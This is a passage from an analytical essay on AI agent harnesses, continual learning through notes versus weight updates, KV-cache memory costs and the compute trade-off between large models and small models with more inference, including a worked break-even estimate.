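Even if models learn to do what each harness does for them, developers can build new harnesses for harder jobs. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes the history as a race between what harnesses require of models and what models can do. AutoGPT required more than the models of 2023 could do. Programming assistants then kept a person in charge, and by late 2024 they required less than the models could do. Claude Code gave control of the loop back to the model in 2025, when models had become reliable enough, and its developers designed it with the next model in mind. McAteer expects models to keep taking over parts of the harness and engineers to keep deleting those parts.

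If he is right, a particular harness gives a temporary advantage that developers have to renew with each generation of models. The weak version of the argument could still hold, as long as there are always new jobs that models can do only with support. The evidence from Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that more elaborate support already adds little for software repairs of a few hours, though it may still help more with longer or less familiar jobs.

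Training cannot replace some parts of a harness. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can absorb a way of reasoning but not live access to the outside world, such as what a customer wrote this morning. Komesarook (2026), in *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold*, adds that some information doesn't exist until the agent acts, such as the other side's reply in a negotiation. Someone also has to keep records for auditors and approve risky decisions, however capable the model is. He wrote this for Laminar, a company with a commercial interest in agent software, but he concedes that most of the structure built to work around models' weaknesses will disappear.

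Permissions also have to stay outside the model, because training and prompt instructions can make a forbidden action less likely but can't rule it out. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* recommends giving a model wide freedom in training, where mistakes are harmless and useful for learning, and narrow permissions when it works with real data.

Not all of these permanent parts support premise 4. With an approval step, the shop's owner may be willing to let the agent issue refunds, but the step won't make the agent better at working out who is owed one. Access to the shop's records does let the agent do more, and any future model will need it too. Providing that access takes very little engineering, since a simple loop with a command line is enough.

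## Whether lasting learning requires changing the weights

An agent with access to the shop's records can look up whatever someone has written down. A clerk who has worked there for six months also knows which suppliers send late invoices, which customers will argue, and what the owner means by "soon". According to premise 5, an agent can learn everything of this kind that it needs without any change to its weights.

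Learning of this kind is called continual learning. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes it as accumulating knowledge step by step from experience, and notes that people can learn new skills without damaging old ones. Researchers used to study it mainly as a problem of training weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, takes a broader view and looks at when a system learns, where it stores the result and what drives the update. In this broader sense, an agent that keeps a file of useful notes is also learning continually.

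People who disagree about continual learning are often answering different questions: whether a generally intelligent agent needs lasting learning at all, whether, if so, that learning must change the weights, and how soon learning with or without weight changes will work.

### The case from working life

Patel's argument came from his own attempts to use language models. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his podcast. In a passage quoted in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. His bigger complaint was that he could keep adjusting the prompt but never got anything like the improvement he saw in employees.

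Models improved within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. They became good after he rewrote a paragraph and told the model what was wrong, but it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, calls this a "Skill Issue", meaning the user is at fault. He thinks Patel's hundred hours were very little compared with the work someone could put into such tools. An obvious start would be a harness that saved Patel's corrections and added them to the next session's context.

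In June 2026, Patel explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why he doubts that more training before release will fill the gap. Reinforcement learning works well when a developer can give a thousand copies of an agent the same task, such as adding a missing feature to a program, and check the results automatically. An online purchase is just as easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout, so developers have to build imitation websites. No such imitation exists for founding a business or winning an election. The result takes months or years, and nobody can replay events to find out which decision mattered, so an agent can learn these skills only from a small amount of real experience.

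Sutton goes further and treats lasting learning as part of what intelligence is. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital with Sutton and the former student with whom he founded Oak Lab, he says that "All learning is continual" and finds it odd that the field needs the adjective. The two also defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation that needs constant updating. This is a good reason to think learning must continue after training. It doesn't settle whether the learning should be stored in the weights, because an agent can also update a file every day.

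Sutskever sees a different weakness, telling Patel in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, an agent would learn less than a clerk from the same six months, whether it stored the experience in notes or in its weights. His objection counts against the strong version of the argument but gives no reason to prefer either notes or weights.

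### Reading in place of experience

Amodei's main reply to Patel comes from programming. He said users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model doesn't know their code or lacks a year's experience at the company. A new programmer might need six months to understand a large program, while the model reads the code into its context and starts work.

Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it implies that when a record exists, the context can supply what a person learns on the job. So they mainly disagree about how much of the world's work leaves, or could leave, a record.

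Patel's video editors are a harder case. Over several months, they learn what his audience likes and which compromises he will accept. Amodei expects a future agent to learn this by studying earlier interviews, online reactions and past edits, and by questioning Patel and his staff. By asking questions, the agent would create part of the record itself. The shop's agent could likewise ask the owner why certain customers get discounts and save the answers.

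Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Patel compares an agent's notes to a saxophone lesson in which a beginner tries the instrument, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another beginner, and nobody would learn to play that way. But the analogy assumes that the agent starts each session as a beginner. A trained model is often more like a professional musician, who can benefit greatly from a colleague's notes about an unfamiliar concert hall. The analogy is therefore strongest for jobs that require a skill the model didn't learn in training, and much weaker for jobs that mostly require new facts and preferences.

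In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert rejects the comparison with people. He thinks that language models reason, though not as people do, and that systems built on them will also learn continually in their own way. He also thinks human work takes an immense amount of context, which models are only beginning to get. In the comments below the essay, a user who appears to be Lambert says that more context, more compute and better tools will produce the behaviour Patel wants without any change to the weights. In another comment, apparently also by him, the user concedes that Patel's proposal would make a better AI, but asks whether that matters if it is 20 years away. Lambert's case therefore depends partly on timing, and faster progress with weight updates would weaken it.

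*When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong essay, similarly argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for "most practical purposes". If true, that would be enough to support the weak version of the argument but not the strong one.

### Six months of work in one context

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much text an agent would have to keep in its context to retain six months of experience, which is how long people may need to become useful. Someone who reads the equivalent of three research papers a day takes in about 30,000 tokens, and six hours of thought at the speed of speech adds about 60,000. Rounded up, that makes 100,000 tokens a day, or 12.5 million over 125 working days. At that rate, the million tokens that Amodei mentions would hold ten working days.

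Screen recordings take far more tokens. At Epoch AI's rate of two images a second and 250 tokens an image, a million tokens cover about 33 minutes. Six months of eight-hour days would take 1.8 billion tokens.

The main obstacle is computer memory. For every token in the context, a transformer normally keeps the keys and values that its attention heads computed, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is called the KV cache. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer and 128 numbers in each key or value, at 2 bytes a number, needs

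2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB per token. The initial 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Patel uses the same figure for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Contents of the context | Tokens | Ordinary cache | Cache 38.6 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days of text | 1 million | 330 GB | 8.5 GB |
| Six months of text | 12.5 million | 4.1 TB | 110 GB |
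| Four years of text | 100 million | 33 TB | 850 GB |
| Six months of screen recordings | 1.8 billion | 590 TB | 15 TB |

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at the same precision, so the cache for a million tokens is more than twice the size of the model. All customers can share one set of weights, but each needs a cache for its own history. With ordinary attention, the model also has to read the whole cache for each token it generates. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind decided against releasing a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it cost too much to run.

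The last column of the table applies a result from *Cartridges* (2025), by Stanford's Hazy Research lab. *Cartridges* uses gradient descent to train a much smaller cache for a given text. The model quizzes itself about the text, and the questions and answers become the training data. *Cartridges* reports that the trained cache matches the quality of an ordinary one with 38.6 times less memory. Applying the same ratio to months of experience, as the table does, is a considerable extrapolation. Training the cache also takes compute at the start, so it makes most sense for material that an agent will use many times, such as the shop's manual.

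Other designs stop the memory from growing at all. State-space models replace the cache with a fixed-size summary, which they update as they read. *Why we need continual learning*, an essay from the investment firm a16z, presents them as a way to keep agents coherent for perhaps 20,000 steps instead of 20. NVIDIA describes a method that continues to train the model on its context during use, with the same amount of computation for each token. With either design, six months of context would take no more memory than a day's, but the system has to discard details before it is clear which ones it will need. NVIDIA's method also changes the weights, so its success would count against premise 5.

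Patel thinks an ever-growing cache cannot work as a lifelong memory, but he doesn't think the network's design is the main obstacle. He says several ideas already work, including cache compression and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only part of the context.

The record takes up little space, since six months of text would fit in 50 MB at about 4 bytes a token. Keeping it all in the model's attention at once takes far more computing resources. A harness avoids most of that load by storing the text in files and retrieving a few pages at a time. But the agent then has to search for the right pages, and it may never connect a complaint in March with a change of supplier in January if it doesn't retrieve both.

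### Why weights are hard to update

Weights store experience very compactly, but changing them can damage what the model already knows. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* traces this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, to the early days of neural networks, when researchers noticed that training a network on a new task could ruin its performance on an old one.

It happens even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model's output is

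w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights are 1. It correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). A new task requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0). Training on that example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has no effect on it. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer for (1, 1) has risen to 4. The weights 3 and −1 would have suited both tasks, and training would have found them if it had kept including the old example. This remedy is called replay. It requires developers to keep old data and to go on spending compute on it.

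Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, after long training on earlier ones. One explanation is that more and more of their units stop responding to any input. According to the summary of the interview at Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop that regularly resets a few little-used units. Sutton and Javed want to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that experiments with continual learning have used models far smaller than commercial ones, and that larger language models may forget more than smaller ones.

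Some forgetting is useful. For example, an agent that has learned the new tax rate has little reason to keep applying the old one. Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* describes research that treats forgetting as a necessary trade-off, since a system with limited capacity has to drop some information to keep learning.

The other difficulty is the amount of data required. Patel cites Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same aim. A single shop could never supply that much data, and what its agent needs to learn may not apply anywhere else.

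Patel illustrates the difference with another calculation. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has about 0.075 bits of weights per training token. Its cache uses about 2.6 million bits per token of context, roughly 35 million times as much. But these figures measure storage, not how much the model has learned. Hazy Research can shrink a cache 38.6-fold without losing quality, so the cache must contain a lot of redundancy.

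### Do weights generalise better?

Patel argues that compression is an advantage in its own right. People keep a few lessons and intuitions from their work, not a word-for-word memory of every day. He mentions people with extraordinary memories for random tables of numbers who have trouble with abstractions and metaphors. On this view, writing experience into the weights would force a model to find the general pattern.

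In a controlled comparison in 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that models often drew simple inferences more flexibly from facts in their context than from the same facts learned through fine-tuning. The researchers invented the facts so that models could not have seen them in pretraining. For example, a model given the fact that code K7 means the reduced tax rate might have to say which code means the reduced rate. There were exceptions, including reversed questions like this one when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning also improved when the researchers had a model draw inferences in context and added them to the training data.

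Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 on Synapse, a Georgia Institute of Technology method for updating what a model knows. The researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as Brazil winning the 2034 World Cup. A second language model turned these into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, and the researchers trained existing models on them. Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of questions correctly with Synapse, compared with 63.3% with one of the best alternative methods. For Gemma 3, the figures were 79.1% and 53.7%.

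Synapse's lead was clearest on questions that linked several events. Ordinary database search was still better for exact numbers, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and the researchers suggest combining the two. Their result fits the earlier comparison, because the second model had spelled out many of the connections before training began. Compressing new facts into weights seems to generalise well when another process first works out what they imply, but poorly when training merely repeats them.

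Neither experiment tests the argument for changing the weights that is hardest to answer. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changes to the weights could create new ones. If language models could only recombine existing concepts, they might never found a new science, even after a century in a sealed data centre with very long contexts and no human help. But a person can define a new concept in a notebook and build on it for years, so there would have to be some further reason why models couldn't do the same with their notes. One possible reason is that a model can read a definition without being able to reason with it fluently, just as the model in the hidden grid experiment could represent the grid but not use it.

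### Eight methods on the same small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares learning through context with learning through weights more directly. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B went through a series of stages and was tested after each one on both earlier and later stages. Of the eight methods, four trained all the weights, two compressed the context, and two changed only text. The two text methods were GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE, which maintains a playbook of notes by adding, keeping or dropping entries.

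In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology. GEPA improved the finance results by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE's notes were only a little more stable. Self-distillation, which trains a model on its own predictions, had the best overall result. It was the only method whose final scores on all three tasks were at or above their starting level.

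Restoring the old finance prompt would have reversed the forgetting with GEPA, because the weights never changed. The forgetting therefore doesn't show that text is a poor memory. The experiment carried only one prompt from stage to stage, but a harness could store a separate prompt for each kind of task and load the right one. Keeping several versions prevented a similar decline in HarnessX.

The second experiment used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA learned the changed facts best, with an F1 score (here out of 1) of 0.24 by the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation lowered that score more, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, handled the changes best among the methods that trained weights, with an average gain of 1.6 points. All these scores are low, and none of the methods looked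 facts up in a database, which is how most harnesses would handle changing facts.

In the third experiment, the model predicted whether a company's share price would rise or fall in the 30 days after its annual report. The signal is weak, and the model's accuracy started at about 50%. After training on successive years, self-distillation reached about 62% on later years. The methods that changed only text became less accurate on later years. GEPA filled its prompt with general advice about financial analysis, which did not help it predict future prices. As Patel expects, compression into weights extracted a faint pattern that the written advice missed.

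The web application tasks were closest to ordinary agent work. Each was a chain of dependent steps, such as creating a Gmail label, renaming it, and then applying it to an email. The researchers tested notes on a larger model than the one they fine-tuned. ACE's playbook of notes raised Qwen-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised Qwen-8B's from zero to 40.0%, but the model was trained on successful attempts by a stronger agent, so this was closer to instruction than to learning from experience. Both models had success rates near zero on ten-step chains.

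These results suggest that where an agent should store learning depends on what it has to learn. Text suits explicit procedures and preferences, while weights seem better for weak patterns spread over many cases. But the main comparison used one small model without written reasoning, and larger models may write and use notes much better. On Snorkel AI's test of learning across tasks, plain in-context learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model, scored highest. To test premise 5 properly, researchers would need to give two copies of a strong model the same months of real work, let one keep notes and the other update its weights, then compare them on new problems in the same job.

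### From the context into the weights

The most promising way to update weights during use starts with learning in context. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method for tasks that lack the score ordinary reinforcement learning needs. Patel describes how an agent could use the same idea after a long session of work. The procedure is nearly the same as the one Zhao and colleagues used to train a model to work without its harness. The teacher is a copy of the model that still has the session's context, including its mistakes and the corrections it received. The student is a copy without that context, and it attempts the task. The teacher provides a signal at every token, so nobody has to score the finished task. The student learns only what changes its own behaviour on the task, without memorising a transcript of the session, so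 training should overwrite less of what it already knows. However, if the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its attempt follows a path the teacher would never have taken. Patel mentions a possible fix, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards.

This method makes premise 2 more important, because the student can learn only what the teacher has already learned from its context. Learning in context may also make weight updates safer. In a talk at ICML 2026, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan presented tests of the idea that a model can change its weights in a more targeted way if it recognises its current task from context. If so, changing the weights would extend in-context learning instead of replacing it.

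Patel also describes a more speculative method that he calls dreaming. The agent would build a simulation of its workplace and practise in it between sessions, and this training would change its weights. He compares it to EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. EfficientZero learns this quickly because it simulates dozens of games for each real step. A workplace such as a shop is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, especially because of its customers.

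### How near lasting learning is

Agents already learn from notes and retrieved records, although they still have to choose well what to save and when to look it up. Lambert reported that ChatGPT's memory had become far better for him, and he expected such features to seem "magical" within 18 months. One reader replied that a model with these features is like a person with amnesia who relies on a very long diary.

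Weight updates for individual users are less advanced, and no frontier model had them when *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* appeared. In February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance that the problem of a single model learning on the job would be solved within a year or two. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work beside someone for a week and, if it gets a thumbs up, add what it learned to its weights. He doesn't specify the method and says it may be one nobody knows yet.

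Several groups are working on models that keep learning by updating their weights. The founders of Engram, a start-up, say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that their models are "always training". They also say that models are now limited more by poor understanding of new and changing contexts than by a lack of raw intelligence, a view in which they have an obvious interest. In a talk, *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, Shenfeld's co-author Hübotter (2026) points to open software that already uses self-distillation and calls it "Claude Code, but updating model weights".

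In November 2026, researchers from six American universities went further and let a model edit its own weights without a training algorithm. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter model had access to graded answers to practice math problems and could test an edit up to 20 times. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, while three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The Rio Times found no independent replication. Each session started from the original weights, so the model never built on an earlier improvement.

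## Whether this route avoids scaling or moves it elsewhere

Keeping months of experience in context, retrying failed steps and training a model on its own sessions all use compute. A developer who relies on these methods might manage with a smaller model but still need as many chips as before. In-context learning and scaffolding would then be an alternative to larger models but not to scaling. That depends on where AI companies have put their compute, and on how much extra computation a small model needs to do the same work as a large one.

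### Less training compute for GPT-5

Each full generation of GPT used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the pretraining needed to stay on trend at 10²⁷ operations. It also quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

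Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million.

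OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on larger models are slower and cost more, good training tasks take a while to collect, and it faced pressure from competitors. The comparison is therefore between a large model with little of the new training and a smaller one with a lot of it, so it can't show that size had stopped helping. It isn't evidence for the harness either, because post-training changes the weights.

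The saving was possible only because post-training started from so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pretraining would match it after eight months, and another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

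### What outsiders know about 2026

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. There is no good public estimate of the size or training compute of Astra or any other closed model from 2026, so nobody outside the companies can directly check a claim that size has stopped mattering. The cost of using a model is a poor guide to its size. Koc and colleagues estimated that on ShellBench's everyday tasks, the tokens for an attempt by GPT-6.1 Sol cost about one-sixth as much as those for an attempt by Astra, although the two models' pass rates differed by only 1.1 points. Sol may be smaller, but it may also use fewer tokens, or OpenAI may accept a lower margin on it.

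The indirect evidence is mixed. Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. METR guessed that AI help for researchers accounted for about 80% of the speedup. However, training compute may still have been growing at its usual rate and contributing to progress as before.

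Coding agents that help researchers also use compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

Total spending can at least be tracked from public figures. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. A one-gigawatt data centre costs around $38 billion to build and equip. In June 2026, the combined cash investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

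These totals combine training, experiments and customers' use, so they don't show whether models are getting larger. Even in 2024, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. A company can release a smaller model and still increase its total compute, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

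### How inference compute replaces size

A small model can use extra inference compute to reason for longer or to make more attempts. Attempts are easier to calculate. If a model solves a task with probability p each time, the attempts are independent and a perfect checker picks out any success, then the chance of success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a large model solves a task 40% of the time, and a model a tenth of its size solves it 10% of the time. Five attempts give the small model a 41% chance of solving it at least once and, if all attempts are equally long, use half as much compute as one attempt by the large model. If the small model's chance were only 1% per attempt, it would need 51 attempts to match the large model, using about five times as much compute. If it could never solve the task, more attempts would not help.

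Longer reasoning follows a similar pattern. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 with a chart of its results on AIME, a mathematics competition. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reads the chart as showing that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. He finds the same climb with several other models and reasoning-heavy tests, though some combinations of model and test level off below 80%.

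Ord also examined why the first reasoning models outperformed the models they were built on. Reinforcement learning improved the answers somewhat even when the length of the reasoning stayed the same, but much more of the gain came from teaching the models to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. This shifted compute from training to use, since training took perhaps 1% more compute than before, while each answer with the longer reasoning took about 30 times as much.

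From such charts and two earlier estimates, Ord derives rough exchange rates.

| Increase in training | Increase in inference compute with a similar effect |
|---|---|
| 10 times the reinforcement learning | 3 times |
| 10,000 times the reinforcement learning | 100 times |
| 100 times the pretraining | 1,000 times |

According to the last row, a developer can replace a much larger training run with more inference, but only inefficiently. The first row fits results from some newer models. OpenAI's o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to perform equally well on software repairs and a set of hard science questions. Ord would expect that ratio if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

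Agents eventually gain very little from using more tokens. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), examines a chart that METR published with its tests of GPT-5. As each agent used more tokens, the length of the tasks it could complete grew quickly, then slowly, then hardly at all. Ord defines saturation as the point where 10% more spending makes the tasks only 1% longer, a threshold he acknowledges is arbitrary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference compute.

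More reasoning can also make up for a poor harness. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply with reasoning effort in the plain harness but hardly at all in the one that preserved its reasoning between turns. Astra probably used at least some of the extra inference in the plain harness to repeat earlier reasoning.

It is hard to say how much inference compute has contributed to recent progress overall. Epoch AI found that reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. But developers increased both inference compute and reinforcement learning over the same few months, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

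### What a harness adds to the bill

Two harnesses can reach nearly the same pass rate while using very different numbers of tokens. In Vats and Golev's comparison, harnesses differed by up to 40 times in tokens per solved task. Vats and Golev also count turns in which the agent does nothing useful as a burden on the person waiting. Liu and Han cite a leaderboard on which a model scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, but used 65 times as many input tokens in the lower-scoring one. On a single task with the version-control program Git, another model used 139 times as many tokens in its worst harness as in its best.

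In their own tests, Liu and Han compared costs in money instead of tokens. They ran each model on the same tasks with three harnesses. With some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another model it cost three to four times as much. Costs can differ less than token counts partly because an agent resends much of the same text at every step, and providers charge less for text they have stored from the previous call.

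Liu and Han trace the differences in token use to the instructions sent with every step, the amount of history kept, and the number of steps. Over 50 steps, Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions come to 830,000 tokens and mini-SWE-agent's to 40,000. But a harness that sends little per step can still use the most tokens overall if the model takes more steps or the history grows unchecked. Making a harness more elaborate doesn't necessarily improve results enough to justify the extra tokens, either. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in score.

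### A break-even case

Suppose one developer trains a dense model (one that uses every weight to process every token) with 10¹² parameters, and another trains a dense model with 10¹¹ parameters and relies on its harness. Both use 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio from the 2022 scaling law. By the 6ND rule, training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for the large model and 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the small one.

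The large model needs 100,000 tokens for a task, which by the 2N rule costs 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Assume that the small model needs 40 times as many tokens to do the same task equally well. Each token costs a tenth as much, so the task costs 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, four times what the large model uses. The small model saves a great deal in training and loses a little on every task. The two totals are equal at

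(1.2 × 10²⁶ − 1.2 × 10²⁴) / (8 × 10¹⁷ − 2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 200 million tasks

Below that number, the small model takes less compute overall. At the break-even point, each system has used about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Training accounts for three-quarters of the large model's total and less than 1% of the small one's.

Two hundred million tasks is far more than one firm would need, but not many for a popular service. Koc and colleagues cite a figure of more than 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT in February 2026. If a quarter of them each requested one such task, the service would pass the break-even point.

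The result depends heavily on the assumed multiple of 40, which is the largest gap Vats and Golev found between harnesses running the same model. That gap does not measure how many more tokens a small model needs than a large one.

| Tokens the small model needs, compared with the large one | When the small model takes less compute overall |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 times | Always |
| 20 times | Below about 590 million tasks |
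| 40 times | Below about 200 million tasks |
| 100 times | Below about 66 million tasks |
| 1,000 times | Below about 6 million tasks |

The last row corresponds to Ord's exchange rate. The large model has 100 times the training compute, so by his estimate the small one would need about 1,000 times its usual inference compute to match it. If his estimate applies here, 40 is optimistic.

The most important assumption is that the two models succeed equally often. If the small model succeeded only half the time, and a reliable check allowed it to try again, it would need two attempts per task on average, and the break-even point would fall to about 85 million tasks. If it always failed on the same tasks, it could not replace the large model on them, however little it cost to run.

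Other assumptions matter less or could move the break-even point in either direction. Training the small model on as many tokens as the large one would lower the break-even point only to 180 million tasks, and might well reduce the number of tokens the small model needs per task. Counting the compute used for experiments could raise the break-even point a lot, to about two billion tasks if developing each model took ten times the compute of its final training run. The calculation also leaves out the extra work of attending to long contexts, the savings from stored text, and mixture-of-experts designs.

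### Do inference costs limit progress?

Ord thinks the shift towards inference will slow progress. He estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation, which took 100 times as much pretraining, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford the early increases because they started from so little, but in October 2025 he estimated that only about one more tenfold increase would be cheap. Further gains would then have to come from inference, which users pay for on every task. He also argues that more inference gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent. If general intelligence means being able to do the work, this distinction matters mainly when the extra time costs too much or no longer helps.

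Ord's figures from METR's chart suggest that agents can cost too much. He calculates an hourly cost by dividing the price of a task by the time a person would need for it. People cost $120 an hour. At their most economical task length, agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At the limit of its ability, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Ord warns that METR's prices for some OpenAI models were only estimates and that the true costs may be several times lower.

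METR has since proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the point at which an agent becomes more expensive than a person. The Decoder reports a value in the low thousands of dollars for work on NanoGPT, a small language model. The test did not include later models such as Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance.

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. It agreed that extra inference is often a better use of compute than extra reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already do, and that harder tasks tend to need longer outputs. But it doubted his ratio of 10,000 to 100 between reinforcement learning and inference compute, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its chart and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. In another study, at a much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning method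 improved more than twice as steeply as a common alternative. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was such a small part of the budget.

Its main objection was that Ord's costs describe each model when it was new. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath's mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold at a yearly rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also estimates that the price of a given benchmark result falls five- to tenfold a year, but notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more costly models.

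For a buyer, using more inference in place of a larger model becomes a better deal every year. A buyer who finds the harness too expensive for a job today can wait a year and perhaps pay a fifth as much. Fortune (2026) reported in September that tokens were starting to sell like a commodity. Epoch AI expects demand from agents with long contexts to make the best models more expensive, and expects everyday users to move to smaller models that soon match today's best.

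Cheaper compute alone doesn't favour the small model, however. If every operation cost a tenth as much, so would training and inference, and the break-even point would stay at 200 million tasks. It moves in the small model's favour only if that model comes to need fewer tokens relative to the large one, or if developers learn to train small models better.

One way they do this is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the measured fall in prices may be partly illusory. There is probably also a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however it is trained. Distillation also requires someone to train the larger model first. If the large model in the break-even case existed only to teach the small one, its training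 compute would count towards the small one's total. The small model would then take more compute both to train and to run on each task, so its total would always be higher.
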